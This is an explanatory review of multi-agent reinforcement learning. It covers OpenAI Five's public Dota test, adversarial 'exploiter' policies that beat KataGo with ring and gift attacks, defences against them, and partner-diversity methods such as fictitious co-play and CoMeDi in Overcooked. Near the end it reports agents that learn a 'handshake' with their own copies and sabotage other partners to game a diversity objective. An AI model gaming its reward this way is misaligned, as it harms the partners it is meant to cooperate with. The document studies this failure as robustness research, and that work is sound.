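Berner and colleagues tested the lane rule separately and found that it made little difference. They also trained an agent with 80 heroes instead of 17, which slowed early learning by only about 20%. But they measured how quickly the agents improved, not how well they handled unusual opponents, and they did not train an agent without the 20% of games against old versions. So it is unclear how much of OpenAI Five's strength against unfamiliar teams came from random conditions and how much from playing old versions.

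### The champions and the public

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a team of commentators, then lost a third in which the audience picked its heroes. It also lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, and both of its games at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. From October onwards it won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams. The last two were against OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April 2019.

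Five days later, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for four days. Berner and colleagues wanted to find out whether creative or unusual play could consistently exploit the agent. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so 13 of those wins came from teams that had already beaten it.

The 99.4% figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some of them before the main game began, and OpenAI counted all of these as wins. Without them, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. This lower figure probably understates the agent's performance, since people often quit when they were losing.

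The public test provides less evidence about exploitability. The average team played just over two games, which is hardly enough to learn how an opponent plays. The professional testers who found a way to beat the Capture the Flag agents needed six hours on one map. Dota players also had to choose from the 17 heroes that the agent had trained with, so nobody could use any of the other 100 against it.

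OpenAI later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, using the same method and about a fifth of the computing power. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. This kind of self-play could therefore produce a much stronger agent than the version that beat OG, and Rerun's results are no reason to think that the lack of a league limited that version. But OpenAI did not train a Dota league for comparison, or an exploiter against the finished agent.

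### An exploiter for KataGo

In Go, researchers did train an exploiter, against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests plausible moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined. KataGo trains by playing itself with search, and the network learns to predict the moves that the search chose. This follows AlphaZero, which kept a single network throughout training (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *AI in Human-computer Gaming*).

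Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained what they call an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. It is an exploiter like those in AlphaStar's league, except that the victim does not learn from its losses. Training worked as follows:

1. The exploiter started with random weights and played against the victim instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
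2. When searching ahead, the exploiter used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. Wang and colleagues could ask that network about any position but did not use its internal weights.
3. The first opponent was an early KataGo checkpoint. Once the exploiter won often enough, it moved on to later checkpoints and then to the strongest network with more and more search.

The first exploiter won by taking advantage of the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed early in games it was winning easily, before it had removed the exploiter's stray stones from its territory. Under the computer rules KataGo trained on, territory that still contained those stones did not count. The exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power KataGo had used. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from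 passing until it was safe, and the exploiter lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They trained a second exploiter against the patched program, this time with 14% of KataGo's training computation. Its results did not depend on the patch. These are its win rates against the original version:

| KataGo's search per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
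| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but at 10 million visits a move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, which is far too slow for a practical defence.

### How the trick works

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both. When two opposing groups surround each other, the players often race to capture first.

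The exploiter lets KataGo surround some of its stones, which look dead. KataGo's stones gradually form a ring around them, and the exploiter encircles the ring from outside. In one game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this took more than 100 moves. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate falls very late, often one move before KataGo loses the whole ring.

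KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a likely explanation in Go Magic's edited podcast interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players use a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false, and gives no protection, if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This fails for groups that loop back on themselves, where two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. People find this strange too, but quickly understand it once someone explains it. Wu thinks a network learns similar shortcuts from ordinary groups and applies them to rings, which are very rare in its training games.

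The exploiter beats KataGo, which plays far above human level, but loses to human amateurs. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the view of Czarnecki and colleagues that real games become more transitive as players get stronger.

People can copy the strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the exploiter's games, then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help and won more than 90% of his games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since beaten several more programs in this way.

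In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, which the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), puts at about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and Shin had five hours per game. He won the second game with an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, followed by an accurate endgame. The third was a contest over territory without fierce fighting, according to 信報財經新聞, in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), and neither newspaper mentions a ring.

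### Public play did not reveal the weakness

Wu had known for some time that Go programs misjudge rings of stones. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he wrote as lightvector that he had tested other programs when the weakness was first found, around 2020 or 2021, and that they shared it. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the weakness to beat it before a trained exploiter did so in nearly every game.

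This weakens the evidence from OpenAI Five's public test. If KataGo's users missed a nearly unbeatable strategy for three years, 3,193 teams could have missed one in four days. Dota 2 may also be harder to exploit than Go. A Dota game contains thousands of small decisions, so one misjudgment may do less damage than losing a huge group of stones does in Go. Training an exploiter against the frozen agent would have settled whether OpenAI Five had such a weakness.

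### Three defences against the ring attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 KataGo, playing without search, beat the original exploiter in 94.1% of games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against patched versions, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

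In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later KataGo networks and also tested two defences of their own. They trained new exploiters against each defended program.

| Defence | New exploiter | KataGo's visits | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
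| More such positions, KataGo of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The ninth round's exploiter | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Exploiter trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Exploiter trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different kind of network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the exploiter gets KataGo to give up two stones needlessly in a position where KataGo must recapture immediately. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the exploiter's dead stones comes back to life. KataGo receives information about this rule as an input, so the mistake is hard to explain. The exploiter used 6% of the computing power that went into training its victim. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

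For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest exploiter, trained the exploiter against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In the defence phases, KataGo played the exploiter in 18% of games and itself in the rest. With a moderate amount of search, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier exploiters. But the next exploiter generally found another way to win, always using a ring but changing its size or the arrangement of stones inside. To a human, these rings look much alike and are no harder to defend against.

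For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network built up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but an exploiter beat it with rings as well. Even the original exploiter, which had never played against this kind of network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Convolutions are therefore not the whole cause, though a much larger transformer might still do better. KataGo's strongest network is now a transformer too, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*.

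Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the great majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved because size, shape, eyes and neighbouring groups can combine in so many ways that the network will misjudge some rare arrangements, however many examples he adds.

### Does self-play leave blind spots?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. At least seven Go programs had it, and all of those whose design is public learned in the style of AlphaZero. Two copies of the same network make the same mistakes. If both misjudge a ring, the opponent has no reason to attack it and its owner has no reason to defend it. Neither loses because of the error, so training has little to correct. An exploiter avoids this problem because it is rewarded for finding whatever makes the victim lose.

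This is a good argument for training against different opponents, but the evidence is indirect. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional network as the cause, but deep learning in general may still handle rare shapes badly, however the training games are produced. To tell whether the weakness comes from a lack of varied opponents or from deep learning itself, someone would have to train a Go program in a population and then attack it. Both teams suggest population methods, including PSRO, as possible remedies.

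*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) gives the idea some support. It reports a small experiment in which agents trained with a population did better against new exploiters than agents trained by self-play. Larger populations could help more. However, some of the self-play agents were already hard to exploit, and training with a population took more compute.

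Self-play can also be changed without a league. Tseng and colleagues list DeepNash's method as another candidate, and Stratego agents trained without a population have done well against strong human players. Unlike Stratego, Go has no hidden information, so it is uncertain whether the same approach would remove KataGo's errors.

### Do exploiters close only the holes they find?

Leagues could have the same weakness as the Go defences. Each round of training taught KataGo to beat the exploiters it had met, but a new exploiter then won with a variation of an earlier attack. AlphaStar's main agents learned from frozen exploiters in a similar way. If a network learns each attack separately, a league will make it robust only to the attacks its exploiters have found.

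Evidence from other games fits this view. Huang and colleagues included exploiters in their copy of AlphaStar's league, but its main agent still had a severe weakness. In a fighting-game experiment, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that nearly all the agents trained against other agents were harder to exploit than one trained only against the game's built-in opponents. But even the best agent from the league in *FightLadder* lost nearly every game to a new exploiter.

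Yet nine rounds of practice also made KataGo harder to beat in ways it had not practised, provided it had time to search. The separately trained exploiter, which had never met the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits after 1,401 GPU-days of training, but only 4% at 4,096. The original exploiter, after 2,223 GPU-days, won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended program. The protection was limited. The ninth round's exploiter, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

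The arms race was also not a fair test of a league. It used a single line of exploiters, each continuing from the one before, which encourages small variations on the same trick. AlphaStar's league ran several exploiters at once and reset them to avoid this. KataGo also faced only nine exploiters, far fewer than AlphaStar's main agents did. A Go league that reset its exploiters might find the gift attack, the passing trick and other attacks that are still unknown.

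Opponents can also be useful without being exploiters. In Ananda Kumar's card-game experiments, the training recipe that did best against outside opponents used fixed opponents in 58–60% of late training games, about twice the share in the recipe that did best inside the league. But an agent could do well against outside opponents on average and still have a weakness like KataGo's.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But finding the attacks is difficult. In their nine rounds, training the exploiters took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, so a Go league of this kind would have to use most of its computing power on exploiters or find a much more efficient way to train them.

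## Fictitious co-play in Overcooked

The exploiters that beat KataGo were trained to make it lose, but in a cooperative game, an agent trained by self-play can fail even with a partner who wants it to succeed. Fictitious co-play (FCP) addresses this by training one agent with a pool of varied, frozen partners. DeepMind researchers introduced the method in 2021 and tested it in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen.

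### Five kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the simplified game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* because existing games were a weak test of coordination. AI agents had won alongside human teammates in Capture the Flag and Dota 2, but perhaps only because the agents were so strong individually.

Two cooks move around a small grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while it cooks, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Both cooks then get 20 points, whoever did the work. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of it. A cook carries one item at a time and cannot walk through the other cook.

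| Kitchen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share one small room and easily block each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | The cooks have separate rooms, one with the serving counter close by and the other with the ingredients close by, so they should specialise |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks share a narrow loop and must walk round it in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | One cook can reach only the ingredients and dishes, the other only the pots and serving counter |
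| Counter Circuit | The cooks can carry onions round a long loop, but passing them across the counter in the middle is faster |

Coordination Ring is the corridor example in a kitchen, with clockwise and anticlockwise in place of left and right.

### Self-play agents with human partners

Carroll and colleagues trained agents for each kitchen by self-play and by population-based training. To test these agents without a person in every game, they built stand-ins for human partners. They recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the recordings in half, and trained a network on each half to imitate the players, a method called behavioural cloning. One network served as a training partner, and the other, the "human proxy", was used only for testing.

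As a remedy, they proposed using reinforcement learning to train an agent as the best response to the imitation used for training. When they did this from the start, the agent often left the imitation to cook alone and never learned to play well. They therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the imitation, except in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone.

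The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with their own training partners. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match the score of an agent that imitated humans. Agents trained with that imitation agent scored much higher with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than the other two kinds, leading in three kitchens and about matching the better of the others in two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the serving counter even when a person was blocking it, and people learned to keep out of the way.

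The result also depends somewhat on which games are analyzed. Carroll and colleagues discarded 41 games, including many in which people ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way, apparently to see how it would react. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The agents' habits explain many of the failures. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and would stand waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents relied on traffic flowing in one direction at any given point. When a person came the other way, the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way.

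Population-based training did no better than self-play in Overcooked, but Carroll and colleagues used a population of only three agents. Jaderberg and colleagues had already warned that populations of 10 or fewer are unreliable.

### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations

These results have another possible explanation. The imitation plays erratically, so an agent that trains with it sees a wider range of situations, and that alone might make the agent a better partner. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

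Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the idea without human data. They trained ten self-play agents per kitchen from different random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. They also trained a second set of ten, which still played only with their own copies but started many of their practice games from situations that had come up when agents from different runs played together. The table gives average scores.

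| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary self-play: agent from another run | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: agent from another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

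In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, independently trained agents already worked together almost perfectly, so these two kitchens barely test coordination between agents, though the agents still had trouble working with people there. In the other three, varying the starting positions removed much of the loss in performance. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can cope with unfamiliar situations and is a poor benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

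That conclusion fits Forced Coordination best. In the two kitchens with loops, agents from different runs still scored about a quarter less when paired with each other than when paired with their own copies. Those are the kitchens where cooks can settle on opposite directions around the loop, so clashing conventions probably explain part of the remaining gap.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested a related experiment, training a single agent on many different kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran it in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They found that agents trained by self-play across a vast number of generated kitchens worked better with people than agents trained with a pool of partners in one kitchen.

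### The FCP algorithm

Recording people is slow and expensive, and may raise privacy concerns. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human recordings with a pool of artificial partners. FCP has two stages:

1. **Build the pool.** Train 32 agents separately by self-play for a billion steps each. They differ only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. Save a checkpoint every 10 million steps, then keep three per agent: the untrained network from the start, the one whose score is closest to half of the agent's final score, and the fully trained one. This gives 32 × 3 = 96 partners.
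2. **Train the FCP agent.** Start a new agent. For each game, pick one of the 96 partners at random, and update only the new agent.

The second stage looks for the policy

$$\pi_{\text{FCP}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\;\sum_{c\,\in\,\{\text{start, half, end}\}} R(\pi, \pi_{i,c}),$$

where $\pi_{i,c}$ is checkpoint $c$ of partner $i$ and $R$ is the team's expected score. This is an approximate best response to an equal mixture of the whole pool.

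**Seeds** lead to different conventions because different starting weights give the agents different early preferences, which self-play turns into fixed habits, as in the corridor. Nothing in the method forces the 32 agents to differ, so the variety depends on chance, which seems to be enough in the ring, at least. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined a pool of eight self-play agents trained on many generated kitchens. When holding an onion in the same corner of the ring, some agents preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. The paper's own method has since beaten FCP with human partners.

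Checkpoints provide partners with different levels of skill. The untrained network moves more or less randomly, the middle checkpoint makes some soups, and the final one is an expert. Fictitious self-play also uses past versions of agents, but it does so to keep a competitive agent from cycling through the same strategies. In a cooperative game, past versions serve as beginner partners. They require no extra training, because every agent passes through these stages anyway.

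Freezing the partners keeps both kinds of variety. Suppose 32 agents train with one another instead, and 20 happen to walk clockwise in the ring while 12 walk anticlockwise. If each game pairs agents at random, a clockwise walker matches its partner in 20/32 of its games, about 63%, and an anticlockwise walker in about 38%. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the minority to switch, and each switch enlarges the majority, until all 32 walk clockwise and the population is no more varied than a single self-play agent.

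The 20–12 split lasts throughout training because the partners are frozen. Always walking clockwise matches only 63% of the expert partners, so the new agent does better if it watches its partner and follows. If the partners could learn, they would also adapt to the new agent, which would then have less reason to adapt to them.

The FCP agent has to work out during the game what kind of partner it has. Its network includes a memory, so it can base its choices on what the partner has done so far. It sees the 7 × 7 cells around itself, and the same agent plays in all five kitchens.

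### Tests with unfamiliar agents

Strouse and colleagues compared FCP with three baselines that used the same learning algorithm and network but different training partners:

- Self-play agents trained with their own copies.
- Population-play agents trained with one another, in a group of 32.
- Imitation-trained agents learned to play with a behavioural clone of human players, as in Carroll and colleagues' remedy.

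Each agent then played with three groups of partners it had not trained with: a human proxy cloned from separate recordings, a set of 60 self-play agents with different seeds, networks and amounts of training, and a set of untrained networks. In DeepMind's version of the game, the cooks make tomato soup. Each test game lasted 540 steps.

FCP delivered more soups than every baseline, with every group of partners and in every kitchen. It even beat the imitation-trained agent when the partner was the human proxy, although only that agent had trained with a clone of human players.

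The imitation baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of them for the training partner. The smaller data set did no obvious harm, since their clones, like Carroll and colleagues', played better in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring than in the other two kitchens. But training with a single clone exposes an agent to only one partner's habits. Strouse and colleagues mention other researchers' finding that training with several clones makes agents more robust, and suggest combining this with FCP.

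### Which kind of variety matters

Strouse and colleagues trained three other versions of FCP to find out what each source of variety contributed. The first kept only the fully trained partners. The second kept all the checkpoints and varied the partners' networks, giving some no memory and some much narrower layers. The third varied the networks but kept only the fully trained partners. Every pool came from 32 self-play runs. The figures are the two cooks' combined deliveries per game, averaged over five training runs.

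| Partner in the test | FCP | Without past checkpoints | With varied networks as well | Varied networks instead of past checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

When the training population had no past checkpoints, deliveries with the human proxy fell by more than half, and teams with an untrained partner made almost no soup. An agent that trains only with experts can rely on its partner to do half the work. If the partner wanders or stands still, the agent faces situations that never came up in training.

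The other agents' collapse with untrained partners is partly due to lack of practice. A third of the full pool consists of untrained networks, so the FCP agent had trained with such partners. The result with the human proxy is more informative, because nothing in the pool came from human play.

Varying the networks did not improve performance when the pool contained past checkpoints, but it recovered some of the lost performance when the pool did not. Small networks without memory probably become weaker players, so varying the networks probably varies skill indirectly.

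These figures agree with the later finding of Gessler and colleagues. Past checkpoints lead the FCP agent into many unusual situations, much as varied starting positions did for Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents. The ablation therefore shows that past checkpoints matter a great deal in Overcooked, but not whether the agent learned to judge its partner's skill or just to avoid getting stuck. It also makes the value of the 32 seeds less certain, because the version without past checkpoints had the same expert conventions to learn from and still did badly.

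### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies. After a tutorial and a solo practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with the kitchens and partners in random order. They played with a different kind of agent in each of a kitchen's four games. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly, on a five-point scale.

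Participants earned ten cents per soup. The average bonus of $6.74 implies about 67 soups, or a little over three per game.

Because each person played with every kind of agent, differences in skill between people had little effect on the comparison. Carroll and colleagues had paired each person with only one kind of agent, so a few unusually good or bad players could have skewed their results.

Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 against each), and did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. The version without past checkpoints again did much worse. Teams with the imitation-trained agent beat teams with the self-play agent, as Carroll and colleagues had found, but did not differ significantly from teams with the population-play agent.

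The participants' preferences were less decisive. They preferred FCP to every other agent, but by different margins:

| FCP compared with | Soups delivered | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | more, p < 0.001 | preferred, p < 0.001 |
| Population play | more, p < 0.001 | preferred, p = 0.011 |
| Imitation-trained agent | more, p < 0.001 | preferred, p = 0.047 |
| FCP without past checkpoints | more, p < 0.001 | preferred, p = 0.003 |

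The scores are stronger evidence for FCP than people's preferences are. Their preference for FCP over the imitation-trained agent was only just significant at the 0.05 level, and in the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts they sometimes preferred other agents.

Participants clearly preferred the imitation-trained agent to the population-play agent (p = 0.003), although their teams delivered about as many soups with either. An agent that has practised with a clone of human players may be easier to work with in ways that don't change how many soups the team delivers.

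### Movement and pots

Strouse and colleagues also found that people rarely moved during the games. Self-play and population-play agents train with partners that are nearly always busy, so a person who stops to think is unfamiliar to them. FCP agents train with a pool of partners that includes some that get very little done.

The FCP agent spent 35% of its time moving, more than any other agent, and moved the most in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues take this as a sign that it collided with people less often. Movement is an indirect measure, since an agent could also move without purpose, but FCP's higher scores make that unlikely. Participants' comments also support this interpretation. One wrote that some partners knew to move around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

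In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent used its preferred pot 55.5% of the time, compared with about 57% for people. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot. That habit had left Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent waiting for soup that nobody was making. Pools with varied partners discourage it because the partners differ in which pot they fill.

### The limits of the method

Strouse and colleagues list several weaknesses of FCP. Researchers have to train and choose the pool by hand, which takes time and lets their own assumptions influence what the agent learns. Strouse and colleagues tested FCP on one game, and an agent trained this way learns only that game. They found 32 partners sufficient in Overcooked, but a harder game might need an unrealistically large number.

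Suppose a human convention turns up in 10% of self-play runs. A pool of 32 runs then has about a 3% chance ($0.9^{32}$) of missing it. If the convention turns up in only 1% of runs, that chance rises to about 72% ($0.99^{32}$). The pool would need about 300 partners to have a 95% chance of including it. A convention that self-play never produces will be missing from a pool of any size.

People's preferences can be missing from the pool for the same reason. FCP requires a known, fixed reward, and every partner in the pool is either an agent trained to maximise that reward or an early version of one. A person may have other aims. Some versions of *Overcooked* have more than one ingredient, and *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a game in which a person who dislikes onions brings only tomatoes to the pot. The FCP agent still adds onions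 because no partner in its pool preferred tomatoes, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

FCP agents have similar trouble with partners that play narrow roles. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) paired FCP agents with scripted cooks they had not trained with, and in each of five runs the FCP agent scored zero with at least one of those cooks.

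## How later methods choose training partners

Fictitious co-play (FCP) relies on random seeds to vary its partners' conventions, but different seeds can produce agents that play alike. Teiletche and colleagues, who tested FCP agents with scripted cooks in October 2026, also checked how often this happens. In one of their games, two players score only if they meet at the same landmark, and any of the four landmarks will do. They trained five groups of four self-play agents. The agents in a group favoured 2.8 different landmarks between them on average, and in one group all four favoured the western one. Four agents choosing at random would cover 2.7 on average, so the seeds did no worse than chance, but a pool this small usually misses at least one landmark even when the choices are random.

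The gap was more serious in Overcooked. Fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of the cooking tasks that 20 self-play agents completed, while serving soup made up 0%. An agent that trains with these partners never needs to fetch an onion itself.

Teiletche and colleagues then paired their trained agents with four scripted cooks that each do only part of the work. In this version of the game, someone must also start the pot once the onions are in. The table gives averages per game. PopGen is their method for making partners.

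| Scripted partner | What it does | FCP agent | Agent trained with PopGen partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill only | Loads onions | Served 0 soups | Served 0.7 soups |
| Fill and start | Loads onions and starts the pot | Served 3.0 soups | Served 8.1 soups |
| Fetch and serve | Fetches dishes and delivers soup | Loaded 0 onions | Loaded 5.2 onions |
| Wait and serve | Waits for the soup, then delivers it | Loaded 0 onions | Loaded 5.2 onions |

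With the partner that only fills pots, the FCP agent fetched a dish about once a game but never started the pot, so there was no soup to serve.

The test puts FCP at a disadvantage because its pool had 12 partners from four self-play runs, whereas Strouse and colleagues used 96 from 32 runs. The partners also had not learned to serve, so weak training may explain the missing role as much as similar seeds do. The PopGen agent hardly managed the pot-filler either.

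### Paying partners to act differently

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) adds a bonus for variety to the partners' reward. The *K* partners train at the same time, each with its own copy, to maximise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \eta\,\mathcal{H}(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid o_t))\big)\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the game's reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\bar\pi$ is the average of all the partners' policies in the situation $o_t$. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how unpredictable that average is, and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus.

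In a ring-shaped kitchen, two partners that always go clockwise have an average policy with zero entropy. If one always goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, the average policy is fifty-fifty and its entropy is one bit, the maximum for two options. The entropy is also one bit if each partner picks its direction by coin toss, so the bonus is the same in both cases. The difference shows up only in the game's reward, because partners that choose at random keep bumping into their own copies.

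A single agent then trains with the frozen pool, as in FCP, except that it meets difficult partners more often. With four partners and the settings that Teiletche and colleagues used, the agent plays 40% of its games with the partner it scores worst with and 10% with the partner it scores best with. AlphaStar's league similarly favoured difficult opponents.

A bonus for acting differently can reward differences that do not matter. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two pairs of cooks who divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. A cook from one pair could join the other without trouble, yet the bonus treats their strategies as different. The paper also presents a small game in which two players choose left or right several times without seeing each other's choices. Many sequences lead to one prize and only one leads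 to another. ADAP, which rewards different actions, typically found variations on the common solution and missed the rare one.

The bonus does not guarantee variety in actions either. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently eight partners from each method act in the same situations, with 0 meaning they act identically. Averaged over five kitchens, the maximum-entropy pool scored 0.336 and an FCP pool 0.309. In Forced Coordination, however, two of the maximum-entropy partners acted almost identically, with a difference of 0.005.

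### Partners that play badly together

Sarkar and colleagues judge a new partner by whether it is incompatible with the old ones. If it already plays well with a partner in the pool, it adds little. The score of two separately trained agents playing together is called their cross-play score. In Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, partners train one after another, and partner *n* maximises

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) \;-\; \alpha\,J(\pi_n,\pi^*) \;+\; \beta\,J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*).$$

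The first term is the new agent's score with a copy of itself. The second subtracts its score with $\pi^*$, the existing partner it plays best with. The third, mixed play, guards against cheating. LIPO, another 2023 method, uses only the first two terms.

Suppose the pool for the corridor game already has an agent that keeps left, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without mixed play, a second left-keeper would get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a right-keeper would get 1 − 0 = 1, so the formula gives a higher score to the convention missing from the pool.

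But a partner can earn a high score more easily by learning to recognise its own copy and ruining the game for anyone else. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that starts by putting a plate in an odd place. Its copy picks up the plate, and the two then cook normally. Any other partner leaves it there, and the first cook sabotages the game. This opening signal, called a handshake, barely affects how well copies play together. The pool can then fill with agents that cook in the same way but use different signals, and the agent that trains with them gets practice with saboteurs instead of new conventions.

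Mixed play makes the handshake unreliable. A mixed game begins with moves drawn at random from ordinary games between copies and from cross-play. At a random moment, without notice, copies of the partner take over both cooks, and only the reward after that moment counts. A cook that sees an unanswered handshake may therefore be about to earn points for soup, so sabotage could lower its reward.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this with two players on a line of five spots. Both must move every turn, and they score by landing on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so a saboteur has an obvious way to lose. They trained a second partner with different weights on mixed play:

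| Weight $\beta$ | Score with its own copy (maximum 2) | Cross-play games in which a player stepped off | Perfect cross-play games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 24% |

At the highest weight, the second partner often ended up following the first one's convention, so the weight needs tuning.

Some sabotage returned with a larger pool. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) trained eight partners for a version of the landmark game that ends if a player leaves the playing area. On average, LIPO's partners left the area in 59% of cross-play games and CoMeDi's in 9%. All of CoMeDi's sabotage came from its seventh and eighth partners, which had no unused landmark to adopt because the game has only four.

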